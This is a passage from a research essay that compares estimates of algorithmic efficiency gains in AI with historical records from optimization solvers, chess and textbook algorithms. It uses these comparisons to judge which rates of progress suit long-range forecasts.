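Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sort improvements into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at any model size, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large models. They estimate the Transformer's gain at 20x to 50x, using figures from the 2017 paper that introduced it. For example, the Transformer matched the best earlier English-to-French translation system with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 23 times less than the earlier system's 7.7 × 10¹⁹. Their estimate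 is of the same order of magnitude as Gundlach's 77x. Rotary encoding and layer normalization, which they class as compute-independent, each gave a gain of about 1.7x.

Josephson (2025), a member of the team, estimates in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI, that perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain has come from compute-dependent advances. The log share calculated from the team's own table is nearer 90%, close to the MIT figure of 88%. But the Transformer dominates both calculations, so their agreement adds little evidence.

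The team's experiments are less convincing than its survey. Sanderson and colleagues trained nanoGPT, a small open-source version of GPT-2, at about 50 million and 110 million parameters, sizes too close together to show much about scale. They tested two compute-dependent changes, both forms of attention designed to use less compute. The gains were 0.67 and 0.52 at the smaller size and 0.93 and 0.96 at the larger. The increase with size fits the theory, but a gain below 1 means that a change raised the training compute needed, so neither change saved any. The combined gain from three supposedly compute-independent changes fell from 3.5x at the smaller size to 1.8x at the larger.

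The gain from mixtures of experts may also depend on scale, although Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant 2x. Forethought cites two studies that measure how this gain changes with compute. One estimates 7x at 10²² FLOP and the other 20x at only 10²⁰. They disagree on the size of the gain, but both find that it keeps growing with compute. If it does, the 88% share is too low.

Small experiments can still find such improvements. A commenter on Josephson's essay pointed out that researchers first found the Transformer, mixtures of experts and one of the more efficient forms of attention using at most about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly seven orders of magnitude below the largest training runs of 2025.

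### One series of models, two growth rates

Because efficiency gains vary with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary lab that trains a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers. The models all have the same design, but training compute grows from one to the next at the historical rate for notable models.

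Measured against LSTMs, the lab appears to make rapid progress. Its efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year, because the gap between the two lines widens as the lab's models get larger. After five years the gain is more than 11 times what it was at the start, and after ten years about 130 times. Measured against dense Transformers, which run the whole network on every piece of text, the gain is 2x every year, so its growth rate is zero. If the gain from mixtures of experts does increase with scale, there would be some growth on this measure too, but still with no new ideas from the lab.

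"Exponential progress in algorithms" has no definite meaning unless we specify a reference method and how compute changes over time. A 63% annual gain over LSTMs doesn't help labs today, because none of them would otherwise be training LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a researcher can keep measuring fast progress against an old baseline even when nothing improves on current models.

The effect disappears when the target is fixed. Switching to the Transformer cuts the compute needed to reach a removable loss of 3.4 by a factor of 7.9, and training larger Transformers afterwards does not cut it further. Hernandez and Brown held AlexNet's accuracy fixed, so growing compute budgets cannot have produced their 44-fold gain. The statistical fits are more vulnerable to the effect, because they pool models of very different sizes and assume the same rate of progress for all of them.

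Researchers dispute how badly this distorts the fits. Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artifact of the method, which credits algorithms with extra progress whenever someone trains a larger Transformer. A commenter replied that the data include many models from after 2018, at different dates and sizes, so the fit should show no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. The commenter conceded that compute and date are so strongly correlated in the data that the results are very noisy.

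Scale dependence also affects forecasts that multiply growth in compute by growth in efficiency, as Genewein and colleagues do. This can describe past progress correctly, but if compute growth caused much of the efficiency growth, a slowdown in compute growth would slow efficiency growth too.

### Separating data from design

Ho's other explanation is better data. An experiment published in September 2026 tests this by varying data and model design separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose a published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public collection of training text. They trained a small model for each of the 49 combinations with about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and ran further experiments with up to 10¹⁹. They could not fairly compare the models by loss because the training text varied, so they used scores on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

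At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from 2019 data to 2025 data gave a 12.0x gain, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7x. Changing both at once gave 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. As with the MIT components, the combined gain is well short of the product of the separate gains, which here would be 44x.

The experimenters give several reasons not to conclude that model research mattered little:

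- Careful selection of text probably helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on poor text.
- Much model research has made larger training runs possible at all, by keeping them stable or fitting them into memory. That benefit does not show up as a saving at 10¹⁹ FLOP.
- The results could look very different on tests of coding or problem-solving.
- They tuned the recipes only to a limited extent, and did not study reinforcement learning (training by reward), synthetic text that AI models write, or material from paid experts.

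Other evidence supports the first reason. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Forethought cites a study that found filtering data becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter.

#### A contest with fixed data

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, holds the dataset constant. Contestants train a model with about 124 million active parameters to a set loss as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach uses the contest records to estimate that the compute needed has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 a year since GPT-2, or roughly 30-fold in total between 2019 and 2026.

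This figure is probably a little too high as a measure of general progress, since contestants tune heavily for one target and some of their tricks may not work elsewhere. The gains were slightly larger for smaller models. But the MIT experiments may also have missed something, since they predict a gain of a little under 3x for 2019 to 2023, while the speedrun rate implies almost 7x.

Including better data adds roughly another factor of 10 at GPT-2's smallest size, which raises the rate to about 2.2x a year. Gundlach attributes much of this to how developers now use data. OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-2 with many passes over a small dataset, while recent reproductions use one pass over a larger one. Gundlach estimates that better text alone, at a fixed dataset size, accounts for a gain of only 2x to 4x.

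#### The nanochat comparison

Nanochat is a 2026 model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. By his figures, it cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests one way to break down the fall: 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from optimizations such as fuller use of the chips, and 8x from better data. Only the hardware figure is based on a measured trend. The others are guesses he made to check whether his wider account of progress is plausible.

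In that account, the Transformer was a major advance, and all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 together gave less than a 10x efficiency gain, or about 30% a year. Byrnes treats methods for handling long texts as important but hard to quantify. He also sets aside changes such as reasoning and training on human feedback, because he thinks efficiency does not describe them well.

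Critics objected to that last choice because a small model with such training can match a larger one without it, which counts as a compute saving under the usual definition. One critic also questioned the distinction between data and algorithms, since the practice problems used in reinforcement learning would be useless without the training method.

Another commenter listed more than a dozen techniques from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that the MIT experiments do not cover. Someone from the MIT side replied that the paper covers only innovations up to 2023. Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, raised his estimate of algorithmic gains after these exchanges.

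The table puts the small-scale evidence on one footing. The nanochat rows leave out hardware and optimizations.

| Evidence | What improves | Period | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of recipes and datasets | Design | 2019 to 2025 | 1.24 |
| Grid of recipes and datasets | Data | 2019 to 2025 | 1.51 |
| Grid of recipes and datasets | Both | 2019 to 2025 | 1.57 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Design | 2019 to 2026 | 1.6 |
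| NanoGPT speedrun with data added | Both | 2019 to 2026 | 2.2 |
| Byrnes's guess for nanochat | Design | 2019 to 2026 | 1.3 |
| Byrnes's guess for nanochat | Both | 2019 to 2026 | 1.7 |

At the scale of GPT-2, data and design together have improved efficiency by about 1.6x to 2.2x a year. That rate is close to the 1.68x that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers, and far below 10x. None of these figures includes the switch to the Transformer, which came before GPT-2.

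Scale dependence and post-training may each explain part of the difference from the faster estimates. Distillation can also greatly reduce training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of an earlier language model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. But some of the studies that found fast rates tried to exclude distilled models.

Ho thinks data and scale dependence both matter, but he isn't convinced that the numbers add up. He favors data as the explanation for how models improved in the year before his essay, when training compute grew little. Scale-dependent gains require growing compute, so they cannot account for that improvement.

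### Which causes could last for decades

Some of these causes can produce only limited gains. Large training runs between 2019 and 2025 used roughly 30% to 55% of their chips' theoretical speed, according to figures posted in reply to Byrnes. A developer at 40% could gain at most another 2.5x by using its chips more fully. Lower-precision arithmetic also has a limit, since no number can take up less than one bit. These savings reduce cost and time, but most of them don't change the FLOP count.

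Correcting the balance between parameters and data was a one-time gain. The calculated penalty for using the 2020 rule will keep growing as models get larger, but a developer who already follows the better rule gains nothing more from the correction.

Filtering a finite stock of text can also improve training data only so much, and most of the datasets in the 2026 grid are selections from the same web crawl. Synthetic data, expert-written material and practice problems for reinforcement learning have no such obvious limit, because developers can keep making more. The small-scale experiments did not test these sources, and it is unknown whether they can raise efficiency year after year.

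The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs could keep widening for as long as training runs keep growing, if the scaling lines stay straight. But sustaining the 63% annual gain for twenty years would require raising training compute by a factor of nearly two trillion. The gain is also relative to LSTMs, so it would not improve on what a developer with a Transformer can already do.

Progress on a fixed capability over decades would therefore have to come mainly from new ideas, large or small. The record of large ideas is too short to estimate how often they occur, since the MIT analysis found that no other design change between 2012 and 2023 mattered as much as the Transformer. Forethought argues that larger training runs may allow kinds of improvement that have no effect at today's scale. If so, past discoveries are a poor guide to how many remain, and the future rate could be higher or lower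 than the past rate.

Small ideas have come more steadily. Gundlach expects the speedrun to reach a limit eventually, but thinks efficiency could improve by several more orders of magnitude before then, especially if contestants are allowed to change the architecture more freely. If design alone kept improving at the 1.24x a year found in the grid, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall about 630-fold in thirty years. It would fall about 1.3-million-fold at the speedrun's 1.6x a year, and 2 × 10¹⁴-fold at 3x a year.

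## From cheaper old capabilities to new ones

The second premise is that the progress that reduces the compute needed for old capabilities also brings new ones closer. Most measurements capture only one of the two kinds of progress involved.

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. If the least compute any model used to reach some test score was 10²⁴ FLOP last year and 10²³ FLOP this year, catch-up progress was 10x. Both numbers are observable once the models exist.

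Frontier progress is the efficiency gain available to developers who are building capabilities no model has yet. To measure it, researchers would take the best model a lab can train today without help from a stronger one, then train a model to match it using last year's methods and compare the compute. Nobody does the second training run, because it could cost several times as much as the largest run ever made, so researchers estimate the result. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, gives an estimate of 16x to 60x a year, but for catch-up progress.

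DistilBERT, a small model distilled from BERT, is a pure case of catch-up because it could not have been built before BERT. Epoch AI makes the general point that if a developer's largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce the result with less compute, but it can't produce a more capable model with the same 10²⁵ FLOP.

A better network design can both reduce the compute needed for old capabilities and make new ones possible. When Hernandez and Brown plotted accuracy against training compute, GoogLeNet beat AlexNet at every level of compute, and ResNet-50 likewise beat VGG-11. A developer with little compute could use GoogLeNet to match AlexNet's accuracy using less of it, and a developer with more could exceed AlexNet's best accuracy. VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, but its final accuracy was higher, so the frontier can also advance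 without any reduction in the compute needed for old capabilities.

### The 7.5-million-fold estimate

To get from old capabilities to new ones, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the growth in training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. An earlier OpenAI analysis had found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Over the same years, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 25-fold. (The 44-fold figure includes EfficientNet, which came out in 2019.) The product is a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute.

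Better algorithms account for about a fifth of that increase on a logarithmic scale. Moore's Law would add only about 8x over six years, so most of the rest came from spending more and running more chips in parallel.

The product is meant to estimate how much more compute developers would have needed in 2018 if they had only scaled up the models of 2012. Scaling up here could include more parameters, enough extra data to avoid overfitting (memorizing the training examples) and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

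Hernandez and Brown considered the estimate "somewhat defensible" if it covered only the capabilities of systems trained at close to the peak scale of 2018. By 2020, those systems included AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and some language models. The 300,000x figure then applies by definition, but the 25x figure comes from image classification, so using it for games and language assumes that efficiency improved about as much there.

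The multiplication also assumes that the gain is the same in a training run 300,000 times larger, which is false for any scale-dependent improvement. And it assumes that the 2012 methods could have used the extra compute. If a developer had used it to enlarge AlexNet and its dataset by about 550 times each, ImageNet would have needed around 700 million labelled pictures instead of 1.28 million. The estimate is speculative mainly because nobody trained such a model.

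Forecasters still make this kind of calculation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at roughly 10,000x and multiplies it by about 80x, for four years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year, to get 800,000x. It also warns that the 3x describes the value of small improvements in either compute or algorithms. The two complement each other, so a forecaster can't simply extrapolate performance when only one of them improves by many orders of magnitude. Decades of better algorithms on fixed hardware might therefore achieve much less than the same growth in effective compute from both together.

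### Savings before a capability first appears

Hernandez and Brown thought the 25x gain was probably an underestimate. A measurement of catch-up progress starts when a model first reaches the capability, so it leaves out whatever savings made that first model possible. AlexNet reached an accuracy no earlier system had, but its gain is set to 1 because it is the starting point of their trend.

Their main example is DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games by trial and error. They guessed that reaching the level of AlphaGo, the 2016 Go program, just by making DQN bigger "could easily have needed 1000x or more times as much compute". AlphaGo avoided needing that much compute by combining neural networks with tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves. Efficiency measurements for Go start only with AlphaGo's successors and show an 8-fold gain. If the guess is even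 roughly right, the larger gain came before anyone could measure it.

They suggested that new capabilities might represent 100x or more of unmeasured progress. Including that would raise the 7.5 million to 750 million. They also argued that, far enough back, the alternative to a modern algorithm is brute-force search, and the saving over that is astronomical, though they conceded that such a number might not mean much. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the saving covers an indefinite stretch of history and can't be converted into a gain per year.

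Later work on language models supports the same conclusion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates a 352x efficiency advantage for the Transformer over the LSTM at 2023 scale. A catch-up measurement misses this saving because nobody trained LSTMs that large.

#### An elite team in 2012

These comparisons all assume that without the new method, researchers would have kept enlarging the old one. Hernandez and Brown first considered a more realistic alternative, which was to ask what an elite team could have done in 2012 with a huge amount of compute. They gave up on it because nobody can observe the answer. The closest substitute they could think of was to hire smart physicists and mathematicians who didn't know modern machine learning and have them work on the same problems without access to modern results, which would be very expensive.

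Measured against such a team, the 1,000x looks too high. The team would soon have noticed that a giant DQN was a poor way to learn Go, and tree search was already standard in Go programs. A large cluster would also have helped it find new methods. Josephson found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. With 300,000 times AlexNet's training compute, the team would have had more than 10²² FLOP, while by one commenter's count researchers discovered the Transformer with at most about 10¹⁹.

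The team would have lacked six years of work by everyone else in the field, so it is unlikely that it would have found everything. But the cluster would probably have produced some of the progress credited to later ideas anyway. The unmeasured savings are real, and their size depends on what people would otherwise have done.

### Reasons catch-up can run ahead of the frontier

#### Distillation

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match the probabilities a teacher model assigns to each possible output. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, people now usually use the term more loosely to mean training a model on a stronger model's answers, often collected through a paid interface.

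How much compute this saves depends on what the developer counts. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) distinguishes the compute used to train the student, to run the teacher to produce outputs, and to train the teacher. A developer can leave out the teacher's training when using an existing teacher, but not when building one for a single student.

Training DistilBERT took 3% as much compute as training BERT. But DistilBERT was distilled from BERT, and including BERT's own training brings the total to 103%. If fifty small models were distilled from BERT, each would account for about 5%, including its share of BERT's training. Epoch AI notes that researchers typically count only the small model's compute, so a distilled model appears in their data as a large efficiency gain.

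It is unclear how much of the recent trend distillation explains. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so such labs have an obvious reason to learn from stronger models. But *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that the effect has been overstated. It says that outputs from frontier models are a good way to get a new model started on reasoning, but that they aren't the main driver of progress at Chinese labs and that losing access to them wouldn't slow those labs much.

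*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers some support for that view. Its estimate of 6x a year excludes known distilled models, and including them gives about 5x. The comparison is imperfect because labs often don't disclose distillation. Even frontier models may depend on it. OpenAI's o3, for example, was possibly distilled in part from GPT-4.5.

#### Tuning to benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* examines how much tuning inflates the scores by comparing benchmarks on which major labs have published their own results with benchmarks on which they haven't. It uses only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, to keep the two groups similar in difficulty.

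Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the benchmarks that labs report than on other benchmarks, equivalent to about two or three months of progress. The difference was not statistically significant, but under the paper's formula it is equivalent to doubling training compute. If the tuning built up over many years, that is small next to a gain of 6x a year, but if it all happened in one year, it would cut that year's apparent gain from 6x to 3x. The comparison would also miss any tuning that raised scores on both groups of benchmarks.

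#### Lessons from the first attempt

The second developer to build something knows that it is possible, and often knows roughly how. OpenAI's retraining of its Dota player is a clear example. In the original run, engineers had to modify the network midway. The rerun started from scratch with the final version of the game and needed no such changes, a setup nobody could have used the first time.

Failed experiments add to the difference, because published compute usually covers only the final training run. The first developer may have run many failed experiments that the second can skip.

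### How large the difference is

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the most direct comparison. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves 6x a year among the most capable models and 9x a year among the models with the best algorithms for their compute. These estimates fall to 2.7x and 3.5x if the effect of compute is estimated from all the models instead of three Llama families. Tracking the models that reach a fixed capability with the least compute gives a median of about 10x a year.

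So the most capable models improved somewhat more slowly in both versions. But over ten years, a gain of 9x a year compounds to 58 times as much as a gain of 6x a year.

Data from Mertens and colleagues suggest a wider gap, with 3.4x a year for the gain shared by developers and 6x to 60x for the models that needed the least compute. They conclude that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, while training compute drives most of the advance at the frontier.

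The table shows how much of the growth in effective compute each source attributes to algorithms. The last column compares logarithms so that the two shares add up to 100%.

| Comparison | Growth in compute | Gain from algorithms | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest runs, 2012 to 2018 (Hernandez and Brown) | 300,000x | 25x | 20% |
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*) | 10,000x | 80x | 32% |
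| Language models, 2022 to 2025 (Mertens and colleagues) | 5,000x | 7.5x | 19% |
| Most capable models, per year (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 4.5x | 6x | 54% |

The top two rows assume that efficiency measured on other models carries over to the frontier, so they aren't evidence that it does. In the bottom row, capability rose by 0.55 units a year, of which better algorithms account for about 0.30. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to compute growing 4.5x a year, almost exactly as fast as the largest training runs have grown.

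The 19% share that Mertens and colleagues give algorithms is probably too low as a general figure. At 4.5x a year, compute would have grown less than 40-fold over the period they cover, so the 5,000-fold difference in compute in their comparison suggests that some of the early models were very small. Combining their 3.4x a year for algorithmic progress with compute growth of 4.5x a year gives algorithms a share of about 45%.

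*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also includes a direct check, comparing models trained on the same budget in successive years. It finds a median gain of 0.4 capability units a year, with a range from 0.1 to 1.6. This comes close to observing frontier progress, but most of the budgets are well below the largest in use, and the groups with the largest budgets contain only three models each.

The second premise therefore looks true in a weaker form. Better algorithms have helped produce new capabilities, perhaps contributing nearly as much as extra compute in recent years. But they have probably advanced new capabilities more slowly than they have reduced the compute needed for old ones.

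### Which rate to use in a forecast

A forecast of when powerful AI will arrive needs the frontier rate, because the first powerful AI will have no stronger model to learn from. The estimates above put this rate at roughly 3x to 6x a year, assuming training compute also keeps growing. In the earlier illustration, where powerful AI needs a million times today's effective compute, it would arrive in just under six years at 3x a year. Using Scher's 16x by mistake would give less than three and a half years.

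The DQN argument is a reason to allow for faster progress than this, but a poor reason to raise the central estimate. A single new method might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1,000, but nobody knows how often that happens.

A forecast of how quickly the compute needed to train powerful AI will fall should apply the catch-up rate from the date the first such system exists. Around 10x a year is a reasonable central figure, though Scher's results allow for a faster rate. At 10x a year, a system that first took 10²⁸ FLOP to train would take 10²⁶ FLOP two years later. The forecast should include gains from distillation because the first system can serve as a teacher, although its owner might refuse to let competitors train on its outputs.

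The price of using the system is separate from both rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running models at a fixed level of benchmark performance has fallen 5x to 10x a year, and attributes about 3x a year to better algorithms.

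## How long such trends have lasted and where they must end

The third premise requires the fall in training compute to continue for decades. Deep learning has existed for only about fourteen years, so evidence on whether that is possible has to come from older kinds of software.

### Older records

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), written for MIRI, collected evidence of algorithmic progress in Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that meet a set of logical conditions), board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware.

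Hernandez and Brown put the hardware gain from Moore's Law at about 1,500-fold over 21 years, or 1.42x a year. If Grace's comparison refers to logarithms, algorithms in these domains improved by about 1.2x to 1.4x a year. Over thirty years, those rates would give a gain of 190-fold to 34,000-fold, compared with 2 × 10¹⁴-fold at 3x a year. So exponential improvement has lasted for decades before, but at much lower rates than recent estimates for AI.

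The longest record is for chess. For four decades, programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Go programs improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year for three decades. Hardware accounts for around half of the progress in each game, though Grace calls the chess estimates very noisy.

A later experiment on satisfiability solvers separated the effects of software and hardware more cleanly. As Ho and colleagues recount, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran 2019 solvers on hardware from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of better algorithms had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

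Machine learning was one of the less impressive domains. Grace found that gains in percentage accuracy diminished steeply, and quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought that software for vision and language tended to level off well below human ability. Percentages exaggerate the slowdown somewhat, because a point gained at 90% accuracy can be worth more than a point gained at 30%. Grace also quoted Yann LeCun on AlexNet, whose error rate of 15% had recently beaten everyone else's 25%. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, later added a note that machine learning had sped up since the survey. A forecast that extrapolated the plateau in 2013 would have been wrong within a few years.

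### Twenty-one years of faster solvers

Hernandez and Brown's main precedent comes from operations research. A linear program is a problem such as finding the cheapest way to supply shops from warehouses, where all costs and limits are simple sums. In a mixed-integer program, some of the answers must be whole numbers, such as how many warehouses to open. That makes the problem much harder, since the software may have to search a huge number of combinations.

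Hernandez and Brown found that mixed-integer solvers had doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware, a trend they called surprisingly consistent. Their data came from Bixby (2012), *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*. Companies pay for these solvers, so old versions survive and researchers can run them against new ones on the same machine. Hernandez and Brown also pointed out that Bixby ran Gurobi, which sells such a solver, and had an incentive to show a lot of progress.

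Bixby's main test covers only the first 16 of those years. In 2007 he ran twelve versions of the CPLEX solver, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,892 real problems, with a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. He compared each version with the next, averaged the speedups, and multiplied the averages to get a gain of over 29,000-fold. For the remaining years he used Gurobi's own measurements of its releases, which showed a further 16.2-fold gain. Multiplying the two gives a total gain of about 470,000-fold.

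Hernandez and Brown thought the time limit made the estimate conservative. If an old solver would have needed a year, the test records only 30,000 seconds, so the old solver looks faster than it was.

Multiplying the averages can have the opposite effect, because each comparison includes only the problems that at least one of the two versions solved. Suppose there are three versions and two problems, one easy and one hard. The second version solves the easy problem ten times as fast as the first, and neither solves the hard one, so the average speedup is 10x. The third version is no faster on the easy problem but solves the hard one in a tenth of the time limit, which counts as a 10x speedup. The geometric mean of the two problems' speedups is 3.2x. Multiplying the two averages gives 32x, although the recorded time for each problem fell only tenfold.

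*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Lodi that directly compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX on 1,734 problems. The average speedup was 67.9x, about 1/430 of Bixby's figure for the same two versions. Lodi's figure certainly understates how much longer the old version would have needed, since that version could solve only 15% of a similar set of problems within 30,000 seconds, while the newer one solved 67%. The true average gain could be far above 68x, but measuring it would require running the old solver until it finished.

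Koch and colleagues ran their own tests of solvers from about 2001 and 2020, using the fastest one available for each problem. Mixed-integer solvers had become about 50 times as fast, linear solvers about nine times, and hardware about 20 times. One of the researchers worked for FICO, which also sells a solver, so these results are less independent of the industry than they are of Bixby.

| Problem type and method | Period | Gain from algorithms | Annual factor | Doubling time |
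|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, best of three algorithms | 1988 to 2004 | 3,300 | 1.66 | 16 months |
| Linear, best available solver | 2001 to 2020 | 9 | 1.12 | 6 years |
| Mixed-integer, multiplied averages | 1991 to 2007 | 29,000 | 1.90 | 13 months |
| Mixed-integer, direct comparison | 1991 to 2007 | 68 | 1.30 | 2.6 years |
| Mixed-integer, best available solver | 2001 to 2020 | 50 | 1.23 | 3.4 years |

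Progress on linear programs clearly slowed eventually. In the mid-1980s, after nearly forty years of work, people in the field thought the main algorithm was unlikely to improve much more, but a 3,300-fold gain followed over sixteen years. That is a doubling every 16 months, which happens to be the rate Hernandez and Brown later found for image classifiers. Bixby reports essentially no improvement in the standard algorithms between 2004 and 2012. Koch and colleagues found a 9-fold gain over the two decades to 2020, less than the gain of about 14-fold that the slowdown marker of 2x every 5 years would have given.

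It is less clear whether progress on mixed-integer programs slowed, because the early figure depends heavily on the method. Two statistics papers give later values that appear to continue Bixby's series. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) gives a total gain of 580,000-fold by 2013, and *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) gives 780,000-fold by 2015. Together with Bixby's 470,000 in 2012, they imply gains of about 1.2x a year, down from an average of almost 1.9x. The figures are second-hand and cover only three years, but they agree with the later row in the table.

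The steady doubling also hides a large jump in 1998, when a new version of CPLEX was more than ten times as fast as the previous one. Researchers had spent some thirty years publishing ideas that almost no commercial solver used, and the CPLEX developers put as many of them as possible into that release. Part of the 21-year trend was therefore a one-time gain from catching up on old research.

#### From unsolvable to easy

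Koch and colleagues describe a typical life cycle for a mixed-integer problem. At first nobody can solve it, and almost always a better algorithm makes it solvable. Then better algorithms and hardware both make it faster to solve. Once it is easy, any further speedup comes mostly from hardware.

The giant linear program zib03 illustrates the early part of this cycle. No solver could handle it when researchers published it in 2008. In 2009 one solved it in 139 days, and roughly ten years later a modern solver on a bigger machine took 16.5 hours, a 200-fold speedup. That figure leaves out the first year's progress, when the problem went from unsolvable to solvable.

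The measured average therefore depends on how many problems of each kind are in the test. In a standard 2017 collection of 240 problems, the solvers from 2001 could not solve 149 within a day. Koch and colleagues point out that a researcher could get a speedup of any size by including more of these problems and allowing more time. They left such problems out of the 50-fold average, so they consider it a large underestimate. However, developers tune new solvers on the public test problems, which may inflate the gain.

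### Fields that improved little

Solvers, chess and satisfiability all attracted attention because they were improving. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to avoid this bias by sampling from textbooks. They found 113 families of algorithms in 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, where a family is all the known ways of solving one problem exactly. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the input.

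About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because someone had found a way to avoid exponential growth in the number of steps. The improvement depends heavily on the size of the problem, just as the gain from some AI methods depends on the size of the training run.

| Size of the input | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
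|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

At an input size of one million, the median family of textbook algorithms improved by 15% a year, the same rate that Hernandez and Brown would have taken as a sign of a slowdown in AI.

Progress was also uneven. A family averaged only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, so performance typically stayed flat for long periods and jumped once or twice. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the families then known, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that it fell because some algorithms had already reached their theoretical best, the easy discoveries had run out, or researchers had moved on to approximate methods.

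One example is building an optimal binary search tree, a structure for looking things up quickly. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 one researcher found a method whose running time grows with the cube of the input size, and later that year two others found one whose running time grows only slightly faster than the input size itself. No exact method has improved on theirs since.

This survey is probably too pessimistic a guide to AI. It ignores practical speedups that leave worst-case performance unchanged, which account for most of the progress in solvers. Far less money also goes into most textbook problems than into AI.

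#### How selection affects the comparison

Results on satisfiability give a rough idea of how large the bias can be. Grace found improvements of 5% to 15% a year in regular competitions, whose organizers choose problems without knowing how new solvers will do on them. Surveys using problems chosen afterwards showed much faster progress. Grace recommends treating many of the estimates as optimistic and giving more weight to tests planned in advance.

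Selection affects the start dates of these records as well as the choice of fields. Bixby's linear programming record starts in 1988, with the first release of CPLEX, and leaves out the stagnant years before it. The deep learning record also starts with a breakthrough, AlexNet. A period that starts with a breakthrough tends to show faster progress than the decades around it.

The measured gains in AI are still real, but a researcher who picks a field because it has improved quickly should expect it to improve more slowly in future, since some of its unusual speed probably came from luck or a temporary opportunity.

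### Forecasting from fourteen years of data

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied how quickly technology forecasts go wrong in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They took the historical costs of 53 technologies, forecast costs from each point in the past using only earlier data, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a constant amount each year plus a random shock. A forecaster estimates the constant from m years of data and extends it τ years ahead. The standard deviation of the forecast error is then

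K × √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of the yearly shock. The τ term under the root comes from future shocks, which partly cancel out. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, which adds the same error every year. This second term is larger once the forecast covers more years than the data.

For AI, m is about 14. Nobody has a consistent yearly series from which to calculate K, so suppose for illustration that the gain in a typical year differs from the trend by a factor of 1.5. A forecast would then be off by the following factors, at one standard deviation.

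| Years ahead | Typical error in the forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x |
| 5 | 2.9x |
| 10 | 5.4x |
| 20 | 17x |
| 30 | 51x |

At two standard deviations, the thirty-year forecast could be about 2,600 times too high or too low. The real errors are probably larger than these figures, because Farmer and Lafond found that shocks in neighboring years were correlated. The formula also assumes that the fourteen years of data are accurate, but for AI, estimates of the past rate range from under 2x to 20x a year.

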